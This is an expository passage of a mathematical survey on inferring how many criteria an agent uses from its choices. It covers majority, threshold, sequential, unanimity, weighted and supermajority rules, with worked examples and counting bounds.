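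Even when a tournament needs many criteria, that number is only a minimum, since the agent may also have pairs of criteria that cancel out. The count tends to underestimate even this minimum, because it allows for every profile to produce a different tournament, when in fact many produce the same one. With three criteria and three options, for example, only 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings produce a cycle. This unevenness is also why the count proves three criteria insufficient only from 19 options onwards, although some tournament on eight options already needs five.

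## Decision rules other than majority: choice theory from 1969 to 2015

The bounds in the last section assume the agent decides by majority. Under other rules, the same choices may need fewer or more criteria, and some choices are impossible with any number of criteria. Several of these rules use criteria that leave some pairs undecided, so a criterion in this section is not always a complete ranking.

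### Tversky's threshold rule

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a rule that produces a cycle from two criteria. An employer compares job applicants by intelligence and experience, and considers intelligence far more important. Because test scores are not perfectly reliable, the employer ignores small differences in intelligence and then chooses the more experienced applicant. Suppose a difference counts as small if it is at most one point:

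| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 3 |
| *b* | 2 | 2 |
| *c* | 3 | 1 |

The employer prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* because of experience, but prefers *c* to *a* because *c* scores two points higher on intelligence. An observer who assumed majority rule would infer at least three criteria, although the employer uses only two.

The error does not grow with the number of applicants. Suppose six applicants, numbered from least to most intelligent, follow the same pattern, so that each one beats the next and loses to everyone after that. Three equally weighted criteria with the rankings 563412, 645231 and 123456 produce the same choices. The first two favour the more intelligent applicant in every pair except neighbours, where they disagree and the third decides. The same method works for any number of applicants.

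Unlike majority rule, Tversky's rule with two attributes and a threshold on the first can produce a three-cycle only if the attributes rank the three options in exactly opposite orders. The first attribute must decide one of the three pairs, since the second alone would give a ranking. It can't decide two, because if *x* exceeds *y* and *y* exceeds *z*, both by more than the threshold, then *x* also exceeds *z* by more than the threshold. So it decides exactly one pair, and the third option must lie between that pair on the first attribute. The second attribute decides the other two pairs, and must rank all three in the opposite order to complete the cycle. No two attributes of May's marriage partners rank them in opposite orders, so this rule with two of those attributes cannot explain the cycle he expected.

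Tversky used the rule to design an experiment on cyclic choices between gambles, but thought it too restrictive for many situations. In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) showed that the rule can reproduce any tournament if the agent may consult enough attributes. Their construction uses one attribute for each option. On the attribute for *x*, option *x* is good, the options that lose to *x* are bad, and all others are neutral. Only the difference between good and bad exceeds the threshold. If *x* beats *y*, only the attribute for *x* separates them, so *x* wins whatever the order of the attributes.

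The number of attributes must grow with the number of options, as it does under majority rule. There are at most 4ⁿ × n! ways for n options to exceed or fall short of one another by a fixed threshold. Comparing this count with the number of tournaments, as Stearns did for rankings, shows that some tournaments need at least roughly n/(2 log₂ n) attributes.

### Criteria in a fixed order

Tversky's employer considers experience only when intelligence does not decide. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, studied a more general rule, in which an agent applies a list of criteria in a fixed order and uses each one to remove inferior options. In one of their examples, an arbitrator must choose between allocations *a*, *b* and *c*. The first criterion is Pareto dominance, which favours an allocation if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It ranks only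 one pair, placing *c* above *a*. The second criterion is fairness, which ranks *a* first, *b* second and *c* third. The arbitrator therefore chooses *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, but *c* over *a*.

Two criteria in a fixed order can reproduce every tournament. If the options are numbered arbitrarily from 1 to n, the first criterion can consist of all the agent's preferences for a lower-numbered option over a higher-numbered one, and the second of all the others. A chain of preferences always leads to higher numbers within the first criterion and to lower numbers within the second, so neither contains a cycle. Together they decide every pair.

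In the earlier tournament, an agent prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 1, 1 to 3 and 4 to 2. The first criterion contains the preferences for 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 4 and 1 over 3, and the second contains those for 4 over 1 and 4 over 2. An observer who knows only that the agent applies cycle-free criteria in order can therefore never prove that the agent has more than two, even from choices between 1,000 options.

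Manzini and Mariotti allow a criterion to contain cycles, as long as it never ranks two options each above the other. A single criterion can then reproduce any tournament, because the criterion can be the tournament itself. An observer can therefore learn something about the agent by counting criteria only if criteria are restricted in some way.

### What changes if each criterion must be transitive

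A criterion that does not compare every pair can be free of cycles without being transitive. In the example, the first criterion favours 2 over 3 and 3 over 4 but does not compare 2 with 4. A transitive criterion would have to favour 2 over 4, which the agent's choices contradict.

If every criterion must be transitive, log₂ n + 1 criteria are still enough, with the logarithm rounded up. For eight options, four criteria work as follows:

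- The first compares options 1 to 4 with options 5 to 8, and contains every preference for one of the first four.
- The second compares 1 and 2 with 3 and 4, and 5 and 6 with 7 and 8, again containing only preferences for the lower-numbered option.
- The third does the same for 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8.
- The fourth is the ranking 87654321.

In each of the first three criteria, an option that beats another never loses to a third, so no two preferences form a chain and the criterion is transitive. The pairs these criteria leave undecided are those in which the higher-numbered option should win, and the fourth criterion decides all of them correctly.

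Two transitive criteria are not always enough. The second must decide every pair that the first leaves open, so one can extend it to a complete ranking without changing any choice. Suppose any three options *x*, *y* and *z* appear in that order when this ranking is listed from worst to best. If the agent prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, both preferences contradict the second criterion and must come from the first. Since the first is transitive, the agent must also prefer *x* to *z*. One of the eight possible tournaments on these three options is therefore impossible.

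With 201 options, one can choose 6,700 triples so that no two share a pair. For a given list, a random tournament avoids the excluded pattern in all of these triples with probability (7/8)^6700. There are 201! possible lists, so the probability that it does so for at least one of them is less than one in 200 billion. Almost every tournament of this size therefore needs at least three transitive criteria.

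The stricter condition rules out no behaviour when the number of options is finite. Manzini and Mariotti (2012) prove that an agent with enough threshold criteria can make any choices that cycle-free criteria in a fixed order can produce, including choices from menus of more than two options. Transitivity therefore affects how many criteria an observer must infer, but not whether criteria in a fixed order can explain the choices.

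### Unanimity and order dimension

An agent might instead prefer one option to another only when all of its criteria do. No number of criteria then produces a cycle, because unanimous preferences are transitive. Disagreement leaves gaps, which are pairs without a preference. (Supermajority rules, which require a fixed share of the criteria between half and all of them, can produce both gaps and cycles.)

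Gaps can also reveal a minimum number of criteria. Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced the relevant measure, order dimension, in *Partially Ordered Sets* (1941). The order dimension of a transitive record is the smallest number of rankings that agree on exactly the preferences in the record. It is 1 for a record with no gaps and 2 for a record with only gaps, because a ranking and its reverse disagree about every pair. The tenant's three criteria, *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, would leave every pair of flats undecided under unanimity. An observer could then prove only that the tenant has at least two criteria, whereas majority rule would reveal at least three.

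Other records have a much higher dimension. Suppose there are five flats *a*₁ to *a*₅ and five flats *b*₁ to *b*₅. The agent prefers each *a* to every *b* with a different number, and has no other preferences. For each number, at least one criterion must rank the *b* above the *a*, or the agent would prefer the *a*. No criterion can do this for two numbers. If it ranked *b*₁ above *a*₁ and *b*₂ above *a*₂, it would also have to rank *a*₁ above *b*₂ and *a*₂ above *b*₁, as the agent does, and its ranking would contain a cycle. The agent therefore has at least five criteria.

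Five criteria are also enough. Criterion 1 ranks *a*₂ to *a*₅ first, then *b*₁, then *a*₁, then the remaining *b*s, and the others follow the same pattern. Toshio Hiraguchi proved in 1951 that n options never require more than n/2 criteria under unanimity if n is at least four, so no record on ten options can prove that there are more than five.

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) applies unanimity to a single agent. He describes the agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own preferences and a veto over any change. If two subagents have the rankings *abc* and *bca*, the agent would exchange *c* for *b*, but would keep *a* if offered *b* and keep *b* if offered *a*. Its final option depends on its starting one, but no series of exchanges can leave it with something that all its subagents consider worse. Wentworth used such agents to argue that a system can avoid being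 exploited without maximising a single utility function.

An observer can therefore detect a gap only by varying what the agent already has. An experiment that forces a choice between *a* and *b* hides the gap, and arbitrary tie-breaking may then produce a cycle.

### The fewest rankings behind choices from larger menus

Choices from three or more options can distinguish agents that make the same pairwise choices. When offered all three applicants, Tversky's employer rejects *a* because *c* is much more intelligent, then chooses *b* over *c* for experience. A second employer might first apply a criterion that favours *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, and then one that favours *c* over *a*. This employer has the same pairwise preferences but chooses *a* from all three, because the first criterion removes *b* and *c*.

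Choices from larger menus can also refute the claim that an agent applies criteria in a fixed order. Manzini and Mariotti consider a commuter who takes route *b* when the only alternative is *a* or *c*, but takes *a* when all three are open. No list of criteria can explain this. In each pair, the first criterion that separates the routes must favour *b*, so no criterion can remove *b* when all three are open. Au and Kawai (2011), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice with Transitive Rationales*, narrow the two-criterion model by requiring the first criterion to be transitive and the second to be a standard preference. They find that such agents still make cyclic choices in general.

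The commuter's choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that an option chosen from a menu remain the choice when other options are removed. A single ranking can explain an agent's choices from all menus if and only if they meet this requirement. For choices that don't, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, let the agent use different rankings for different menus. They look for the smallest number of rankings such that every choice is the best option in its menu according to at least one of them.

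They illustrate two rankings with a diner who chooses chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs, which may suggest a better kitchen. The commuter also needs two rankings, *bac* for some pairs and *abc* when all routes are open.

Pairwise choices alone reveal very little under this rule, because any ranking and its reverse together explain every possible choice from a pair. The following table compares what different rules require to explain pairwise choices and, for 1,000 options, gives bounds on the number of rankings that is enough for every tournament.

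| Rule | For a three-cycle | For every tournament on 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of equally weighted rankings | 3 | 59 to 991 |
| Attributes with a threshold, in order | 2 | 48 to 1,000 |
| Cycle-free criteria, in order | 2 | 2 |
| Transitive criteria, in order | 2 | 3 to 11 |
| A ranking for each menu | 2 | 2 |
| Unanimity | Impossible | Impossible |

Kalai and colleagues prove that n−1 rankings are always enough to explain choices from all menus. Let *b* be an option that the agent does not choose when all n are available. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and *b* second. If the agent chooses an option other than *b* from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If the agent chooses *b*, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with that option first makes *b* the best one available.

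Almost all choice functions (complete records of choices from every menu) need this maximum when n is large. The proof first shows that the rankings in a smallest set can all have different first options. If n−2 rankings were enough, there would be two options, *a* and *b*, that no ranking puts first. Let T be the set of first options in the rankings that put *a* above *b*. The agent could never choose *a* from a menu that contains *a*, *b* and all of T, because every ranking puts either *b* or an option in T above *a*.

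The two options can be labelled *a* and *b* so that T contains at most half of the others. A great many menus then contain *a*, *b* and all of T, so an agent that chose at random would almost certainly choose *a* from at least one of them. With 20 options, this argument shows that more than 499 in 500 choice functions need at least 19 rankings.

However, explaining even a simple agent's choices can require many rankings. Suppose a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. With four slices numbered from largest to smallest, the rankings 2143 and 3412 explain the guest's choice from every menu. Kalai and colleagues show that for n slices this habit requires log₂ n rankings, rounded up, which is ten for 1,000 slices. The guest still needs only an order of size and a wish not to seem greedy, however many slices there are.

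The discrepancy is far larger for a voter who orders candidates from left to right and always chooses the median of an odd number of them. With 10,000 candidates, the voter's choices require more than 9,400 rankings and at most 9,901. Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may be better to explain this habit as an attempt to balance two opposed criteria in every choice. They regard a small number of rankings as only a rough sign of a good explanation, because it also matters how simply one can state which ranking applies to which menu.

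### When the rule is known but the number of selves is not

Knowing an agent's decision rule is not enough to identify how many criteria the agent uses. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, studied agents who reach a decision by combining the preferences of several selves. They found that even a researcher who knows exactly how an agent combines these preferences typically cannot test the model without limiting the number of selves.

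In their class of models, each self has its own utility function. The agent combines the selves' utilities by a rule that may depend on the menu and satisfies some simple conditions. A rule that merely adds up fixed utilities would always produce a ranking, but dependence on the menu allows inconsistency. For example, suppose a tenant scores three flats as follows:

| Criterion | *a* | *b* | *c* |
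|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Journey | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Size | 9 | 10 | 0 |

For each menu, the tenant rescales every criterion so that the best flat available gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and adds up the scores. With two flats, this is the same as majority voting, so *b* beats both *a* and *c* by two to one. With all three flats, *a* gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, *b* gets 2 and *c* gets 0.1. Adding *c* shrinks the rescaled differences between *a* and *b* in journey and size, so the tenant chooses *a*.

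These are the commuter's choices with flats instead of routes. No number of criteria applied in a fixed order can explain them, but two rankings are enough if the tenant may choose which one to use for each menu. Under the rescaling rule, the tenant needs three criteria. With only two, *b* could beat *a* in a pair only if both criteria favoured *b*, and *b* would then score higher than *a* in every menu.

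Ambrus and Rozen measure irrationality by the number of times a choice function violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. They show that the number of violations a rule is guaranteed to explain grows in proportion to the number of selves. In an earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), they call the selves "reasons" and the violations "mistakes", and show that at most five reasons are needed for every mistake. This result holds outside exceptional cases and additionally assumes scale-invariance (roughly, that the units of utility do not matter).

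This explains why knowing the rule is not enough. A finite set of options has a finite number of menus, which limits how many violations a choice function can contain. With enough selves, the rule can explain even the function with the most violations, so no possible record of choices counts against it. McGarvey's theorem already implies this for pairwise choices under the rescaling rule, because that rule reduces to majority voting between two options.

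The ratio of five to one means that 20 selves are generally enough to explain four violations. It doesn't estimate how many selves an agent has, because fewer may be enough and the agent may also have selves that make no difference to its choices. A limit on the number of selves can make the model testable, because a record with enough violations may then be impossible. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. In the inverse problem, an observer may therefore have to learn the number from something other than the choices to test the rule at all.

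### Majorities of criteria that are not rankings

McGarvey's theorem assumes that each criterion is a ranking. Gil Kalai, who also worked on choice by multiple rankings, asked what happens if the criteria are instead other kinds of tournaments, which may contain cycles. Shelah answered this in *What Majority Decisions Are Possible* for any collection of permitted tournaments where swapping options in one always gives another in the collection. For example, if a criterion may prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, the collection must also permit the same pattern with the options in different positions.

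Majority voting among such criteria can produce every tournament if and only if at least one permitted criterion has an option that wins more or fewer than half of its pairs. A ranking meets this condition because its best option wins all of its pairs. With an even number of options, every criterion meets it, because each option belongs to an odd number of pairs and cannot win exactly half. Shelah proves the result by combining criteria so that one option is favoured in a single pair and every other pair is tied. Repeating this for each pair produces the tournament, as in McGarvey's construction.

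The exception is a collection of balanced criteria, under each of which every option wins exactly half of its pairs. With five options in a circle, a balanced criterion might favour each option over the next two. An agent with only balanced criteria can never have transitive preferences, because these would require one option to beat all the others and so have only positive margins. Each option's margins, counted as negative where it loses, must add up to zero, since every criterion gives it as many wins as losses.

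*Majority decisions when abstention is possible* (Larson, Matteo and Shelah, 2012) shows that balanced criteria can produce exactly those tournaments in which every preference belongs to a cycle. Transitive choices would therefore refute the claim that an agent decides by majority among balanced criteria, whereas any number of rankings can produce such choices.

Larson and colleagues also allow criteria to abstain on some pairs. They find only one case in which criteria express preferences but cycles are impossible. In that case, each criterion divides the options into an accepted and a rejected group, favours every accepted option over every rejected one, and abstains on all other pairs. One option then beats another by majority exactly when more criteria accept it, so majority rule ranks the options by how many criteria accept them.

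When each criterion only accepts or rejects an option, consistent choices can prove that an agent has many criteria. To rank ten options without ties by how many criteria accept them, the agent needs ten different counts, such as zero to nine, and therefore at least nine criteria. If the criteria were rankings, one would be enough to produce the same order.

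## Criteria of unequal weight: results from 1979 to 2004

Counting all criteria equally is a strong assumption for a single agent. Most tenants who compare flats by rent, journey and size would say that one of these matters more than the others. Under weighted majority, one option is preferred to another when the criteria favouring it carry more than half of the total weight. The margin of that preference is the weight in favour of the winner minus the weight against.

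### Weights as repeated criteria

A criterion of whole-number weight w acts like w equal criteria with the same ranking, because it adds w or −w to every margin. Multiplying all the weights by a common denominator turns fractions into whole numbers, and irrational weights can be rounded to fractions closely enough that no winner changes. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan rely on this equivalence when they treat a population of voters as a set of non-negative weights on rankings.

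Enough equal criteria can therefore produce any tournament that unequally weighted criteria can. However, unequal weights can change how many criteria an observer should infer. Three criteria with weights 4, 3 and 2 make the same choices as nine equal criteria, of which four share the first ranking, three the second and two the third. So the smallest number of weighted criteria that can produce a tournament is at most its majority dimension and may be lower.

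If one criterion has more than half of the weight, the agent's choices follow its ranking, however many other criteria the agent has.

### What margins and winners reveal about the weights

The tournament on four options from the section on McGarvey's theorem can come from criteria A, B and C with the rankings 2341, 1342 and 4123. The weights 1:1:1, 3:2:2 and 4:3:2 all produce the same six winners, because any two criteria outweigh the third, but the margins differ:

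| Preference | In favour | 1:1:1 | 3:2:2 | 4:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 over 3 | A, C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 over 4 | A, B | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 over 1 | A, C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 over 3 | B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 over 2 | B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An observer who knows the rankings can work out the weights from the margins. If each letter stands for the weight of its criterion, the margin of 2 over 3 is A + C − B and the margin of 3 over 4 is A + B − C. These margins are 3 and 5, and their sum is 2A, so A is 4. The margin of 1 over 2 is B + C − A, which is 1, and the same method gives B = (1 + 5)/2 = 3 and C = (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If the observer knows only that the three margins have the ratio 1:3:5, the weights have the ratio 4:3:2. Their scale remains unknown, but it doesn't affect any choice.

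This does not work for every set of rankings. Suppose an agent has five criteria with the rankings *abc*, *acb*, *bca*, *bac* and *cab*. The second and third rankings are opposites, and so are the fourth and fifth. Weights of 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3 therefore give the same margins and the same total, 9, as weights of 1, 3, 3, 1 and 1. Someone who knew the rankings, the margins and the total still could not tell which pair of criteria matters more to the agent.

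Knowing which option wins each comparison reveals less about the criteria's weights than knowing the margins. In the four-option example, the preference for 1 over 2 shows that B and C together outweigh A. Other preferences show that A and C together outweigh B, and that A and B together outweigh C. Any weights fit these preferences if each criterion has less than half of the total. If a triangle represents all the ways to divide a fixed total among three criteria, the weights that fit fill a smaller triangle in the middle, with a quarter of the area. In each of the three corners, one criterion has more than half of the weight.

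Winners therefore show at most which groups of criteria can win, and often they do not show this for every group. Suppose the three rankings are *abc*, *acb* and *bac*, and the agent's choices follow the order *abc*. These choices show that the first criterion wins when joined by either the second or the third. No pair of options sets the first criterion against the other two, so the observer cannot tell weights of 1:1:1 from weights of 3:1:1, under which the first criterion decides alone.

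### The distinct rules for three and five criteria

Sets of weights that let the same groups of criteria win belong to one weight class, and no record of winners can distinguish them. Freixas and Kurz (2017) note in *Bounds for the Nakamura number* that many different sets of weights can produce the same rule. Weights that allow ties add no further tournaments, because a slight adjustment can break every tie without reversing any win.

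The weights on three criteria fall into only two tie-free classes, ignoring which criterion is which. Either one criterion decides alone, or any two outweigh the third. Three weighted criteria can therefore produce exactly the same tournaments as three equal ones.

Five criteria have seven classes, counting those in which some criteria are idle:

| Weights | Smallest groups that win | Ways to assign the weights | Equal criteria with the same effect |
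|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0:0:0:0 | The first alone | 5 | 1 |
| 1:1:1:0:0 | Any two of the first three | 10 | 3 |
| 2:1:1:1:0 | The heaviest and a 1, or all three 1s | 20 | 5 |
| 1:1:1:1:1 | Any three | 1 | 5 |
| 2:2:1:1:1 | Both 2s, or a 2 and two 1s | 10 | 7 |
| 3:1:1:1:1 | The 3 and a 1, or all four 1s | 5 | 7 |
| 3:2:2:1:1 | The 3 and a 2, the 3 and both 1s, or both 2s and a 1 | 30 | 9 |

Published counts confirm that the list is complete. Sloane's *Number of NP-equivalence classes of self-dual threshold functions of exactly n variables* gives 1, 0, 1, 1 and 4 rules that use exactly one, two, three, four and five voters, respectively, for a total of two rules for three criteria and seven for five. The third column of the table adds up to 81, which matches the count of rules with labelled voters in *A002080* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

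The last column of the table shows what an observer must exclude. Four criteria can use only the rules in the first three rows, so an observer who has ruled out five equal criteria has also ruled out four criteria of any weights. Ruling out five criteria of any weights may require ruling out more than five equal criteria, because some rules for five weighted criteria are equivalent to seven or nine equal criteria, but ruling out nine equal criteria is enough.

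The number of classes grows quickly, to 21 for six criteria, 135 for seven and almost 53 million for ten. According to OEIS's *A001532*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had covered the cases up to five in their 1944 book on game theory.

### Supermajorities and the shortest cycle

An agent may also require more than a bare majority. Suppose it prefers one option to another only if the criteria in favour carry at least a share s of the total weight, where s is more than one half. It leaves a pair undecided if neither side reaches that share.

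No ranking can contain a whole cycle, so every criterion opposes at least one preference in any cycle the agent has. The shares opposing each preference in the cycle must therefore add up to at least 1. If a preference requires a share of at least s in its favour, the share against it is at most 1 − s, so a cycle of L options is possible only if L(1 − s) ≥ 1, or s ≤ (L − 1)/L. A two-thirds requirement still permits cycles of three options, a three-quarters requirement permits only cycles of four or more, and a 90 per cent requirement permits only cycles of ten or more.

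Kenjiro Nakamura gave a general condition for rules of this kind in *The vetoers in a simple game with ordinal preferences* (1979). The Nakamura number of a rule is the smallest number of winning groups with no member in common, and it equals the length of the shortest cycle the rule allows. No cycle can be shorter, because the groups that support its preferences have no common member.

Conversely, suppose that L winning groups have no member in common, and assign each group one step of a cycle *x*₁ over *x*₂, *x*₂ over *x*₃, and so on back to *x*₁. Every criterion is absent from at least one group, so it can have a ranking that agrees with every step except that group's. For example, a criterion absent from the group for *x*₁ over *x*₂ can have the ranking *x*₂, *x*₃, …, *x*ₗ, *x*₁. If every criterion has such a ranking, all members of each group rank the options as its step requires, and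 the cycle occurs.

When q of k equally weighted criteria must agree, the Nakamura number is k/(k − q), rounded up. If four of five criteria must agree, no cycle can have fewer than five options. With unequal weights, Freixas and Kurz show that the number is at least 1/(1 − s), rounded up, which is the bound derived above, but it can be higher. If rent and journey each have 49 per cent of a tenant's weight and size has 2 per cent, a requirement of 60 per cent gives both rent and journey a veto. No cycle is then possible, although the bound alone would allow a cycle of three options. In one of Freixas and Kurz's examples, ten players have weight 9, four have weight 2 and two have weight 1, and a group needs 90 of the total weight of 100 to win. The bound is ten, but the Nakamura number is eleven.

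Under a tie-free rule, the Nakamura number is always 3 unless one criterion decides alone. The proof starts with a winning group that would lose if any member left. If one member is removed, the remaining members lose, so the removed criterion and all the criteria outside the original group form a second winning group. The two winning groups share only that criterion. Since no criterion has a veto, all the other criteria together form a third winning group, and the three groups have no common member. The length of the shortest cycle in a complete tournament therefore gives no information about the weights except that no criterion decides alone.

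Undecided pairs make the shortest cycle more informative. If the shortest cycle has L options, the observer can infer that the agent requires a share of at most (L − 1)/L. The absence of shorter cycles sets no lower limit on the share. For example, the rankings *abcd*, *bcda*, *cdab* and *dabc* from the first section yield the same four-cycle and undecided pairs whether the agent requires 51 per cent or 75 per cent.

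A record with both a cycle and an undecided pair also proves that there are at least four criteria. With only three, a cycle is possible only if any two can outweigh the third. At least two of the three agree on every pair, so no pair would be undecided. If the observer knows the required share of the weight, s, a cycle of any length can prove more. Each criterion opposes at least one preference in the cycle, and the criteria that support that preference hold at least s of the weight. No criterion can therefore hold more than 1 − s, so there must be at least 1/(1 − s) criteria. An agent that requires 90 per cent support and still has a cycle must have at least ten.

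### Kalai's theorem on small individual power

Some rules treat each pair of options consistently but do not correspond to any set of weights. Suppose nine criteria form three groups of three, each group decides by majority, and the majority of the groups prevails. Two criteria in each of two groups can then defeat the other five. This rule gives all nine criteria the same role, and the only weighted majority rule that does so is simple majority, under which four criteria would lose to five. Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004) call rules built this way recursive majorities in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*.

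In *Social indeterminacy* (2004), Kalai extended McGarvey's theorem to rules of this broader type. A simple game specifies which groups win, and a winning group still wins if others join it. Kalai's theorem concerns strong simple games, in which exactly one side wins however the criteria are divided into two sides, so there are no ties. Tie-free weighted majorities and recursive majorities of odd-sized groups are examples.

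Kalai measures the power of a criterion by its Shapley–Shubik index. If the criteria join a group one at a time in random order, a criterion's index is the probability that its arrival changes the group from losing to winning. The indices of all the criteria add up to 1.

Under the weights 3:1:1:1:1, the heaviest criterion decides the outcome if it is added second, third or fourth. Its index is therefore 3/5, although it has only 3/7 of the weight. Under 4:3:2, each criterion has an index of 1/3, as it would with equal weights. The index depends only on which groups of criteria win, so all weights in the same class give the same index.

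Kalai proved that for any fixed number of options, a strong simple game can produce every tournament if each criterion's index is small enough. The proof extends Condorcet's jury theorem. The original theorem says that if each voter independently chooses the better of two candidates with a probability above one half, a simple majority of enough voters will almost certainly choose the better candidate. Kalai showed that this result holds for a sequence of strong simple games if and only if the largest index tends to zero.

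A random profile links the jury theorem to tournaments. Kalai and Mossel (2017), in *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory*, use this method for choices from larger menus, and it also works for pairs. The method starts with any list of rankings that produces the desired tournament by simple majority, such as McGarvey's. Each of the agent's criteria is assigned a ranking drawn independently at random from this list. For every pair, each criterion then ranks the desired winner higher with a probability above one half. If all the indices are small, the rule almost certainly chooses that winner. Once the chance of an error on each pair is less than one divided by the number of pairs, some draw must give the right result for every pair.

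In the four-option tournament, the three rankings support each preference by two to one, so each randomly drawn criterion favours the desired winner of a pair with probability 2/3. Suppose 27 criteria form three groups of nine, each divided into three groups of three, and every level decides by majority. Each criterion's index is 1/27. A group of three chooses the desired winner with probability 0.741, a group of nine with probability 0.833, and the whole set with probability 0.926. The chance of an error in at least one of the six pairs is at most six times 0.074, or about 45 per cent, so more than half of all draws produce the tournament. Giving each group of nine a different one of the three rankings would also produce it, but random drawing requires no knowledge of how the rule groups the criteria.

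The jury theorem holds when every criterion has a small power index. If each criterion favours the desired winner with probability p, that winner wins half the time at p = 1/2. As p rises, its chance of winning rises at a rate equal to the sum of the criteria's probabilities of casting the deciding vote. When no criterion has much power, this sum must be large for as long as the result is uncertain, so the chance of winning climbs steeply from one half to almost 1.

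Every tournament is possible if each criterion has little power, but this can also be true when one criterion has a lot. Suppose one criterion has 40 per cent of the weight and very many small criteria share the rest. The large criterion's power index is about 2/3, so the jury theorem fails when p is only slightly above one half. Yet small criteria with another 40 per cent of the weight can cancel it by ranking the options in the opposite order, and the remaining 20 per cent can follow McGarvey's construction to produce any tournament. A complicated tournament is therefore not evidence that power is spread evenly among an agent's criteria.

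The theorem also limits what an observer can learn about the rule. If the agent may have any number of criteria, simple majority and recursive majority can both produce every tournament, so an observer cannot tell them apart from a record of winners. A further consequence, which Kalai and Mossel describe as complete indeterminacy, is that the results for every pair but one do not determine the last result.

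The frequency of cycles could distinguish such rules under stronger assumptions. In *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games*, Kalai (2018) considers criteria whose rankings are independent and completely random. He uses the Banzhaf index, which is the probability that a criterion decides the result when independent coin tosses determine all the other votes. If the largest Banzhaf index tends to zero as criteria are added, the probability of each tournament stays above some fixed positive level. Under some rules, the noise-sensitive ones, all tournaments become equally likely. A rule is noise-sensitive if reversing a small random fraction of votes makes the new result almost independent of the old one.

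Recursive majority becomes noise-sensitive as the number of levels grows, which makes the eight possible tournaments on three options about equally likely. Two of the eight are cycles, so about a quarter of random profiles would produce a cycle. Simple majority produces cycles least often, in the limit, among strong simple games with vanishing Banzhaf power. An observer with many unrelated sets of three options could in principle use the frequency of cycles to tell the two rules apart. But real criteria seldom have independent rankings. Cheap flats, for instance, tend to be small or far from work.

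### Counting tournaments when the weights are free

Free weights do not greatly reduce the number of criteria, by the counting argument of the earlier section. Weights can take infinitely many values, but only the weight class affects the choices. Häggström and colleagues cite an upper limit of 2^(k²) on the number of weighted majority rules for k voters. The k criteria can have (n!)^k combinations of rankings, so weighted majority can produce at most 2^(k²) × (n!)^k tournaments on n options.

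To produce all of them, this number must be at least 2^(n(n−1)/2). Taking logarithms gives the condition:

k² + k log₂(n!) ≥ n(n−1)/2

If k is of order n/log n, the term k² is of order n²/(log n)², which is negligible compared with n² for large n. Some tournaments therefore still need at least about n/(2 log₂ n) criteria. Equal weights are a special case of free weights, so Erdős and Moser's construction still gives an upper bound of order n/log n. The largest number of criteria required thus grows like n/log n whether or not the weights are equal.

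With 1,000 options, the condition shows that some tournament needs at least 59 weighted criteria, the same minimum that the earlier count gave for equal criteria. Almost all the information about the choices is in the rankings, since specifying 59 rankings of 1,000 options takes about 503,000 bits and specifying the weight class takes at most 3,481. Allowing unequal weights also makes little difference when there are few criteria. Counting proves that five equal criteria cannot produce every tournament on 41 options, and that five criteria of any weights cannot do so on 42.

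The same limit does not hold for all strong simple games. Suppose that for every two of the agent's preferences, at least one criterion supports both. Then every two of the groups of criteria behind these preferences share a member, and any collection of groups with this property can be extended to the winning groups of a strong simple game. That game produces the agent's tournament.

A number of random rankings proportional to log n can provide these overlaps. For a million options, 230 rankings are enough for every tournament, whereas at least one tournament needs about 27,000 criteria under any weighted majority rule. To prove that an agent has thousands of criteria, an observer therefore needs to know both that every criterion is a ranking and that the agent adds up their weights.

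## Signs in a pattern that rule out a small number of criteria: 2002 to 2026

All tournaments from a small number of criteria share three properties, so a tournament that lacks one of them must need more. One is a small dominating set, which is a group of options such that every option outside it loses to at least one member. Another is a large group of options with no cycle among them. The third is high predictability, the largest share of criteria that can back every preference at once. For equally weighted criteria and n options, the known limits are:

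| Criteria | Smallest dominating set | Largest cycle-free group | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | At most 3 | At least √n | At least 2/3 |
| 5 | At most 12 | At least n^(1/4) | At least 3/5 |
| 7 | At most 44 | At least n^(1/7) | At least 4/7 |

For example, if no three options form a dominating set, the agent has more than three criteria, and therefore at least five.

### Dominating sets

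In a transitive tournament, the best option forms a dominating set on its own. In a three-cycle, no single option beats the other two, but any two options form a dominating set.

Some tournaments on seven options need three. The standard example is a Paley tournament, which has q options numbered from 0 to q−1, where q is a prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Option *i* beats option *j* if *i* − *j* differs from a perfect square by a multiple of q. For these primes, exactly one of *i* − *j* and *j* − *i* has this property, so every pair has one winner. With seven options, the squares 1, 4 and 9 leave remainders of 1, 4 and 2 when divided by 7. If the options are arranged in order around a circle, each one beats those one, two and four places before it.

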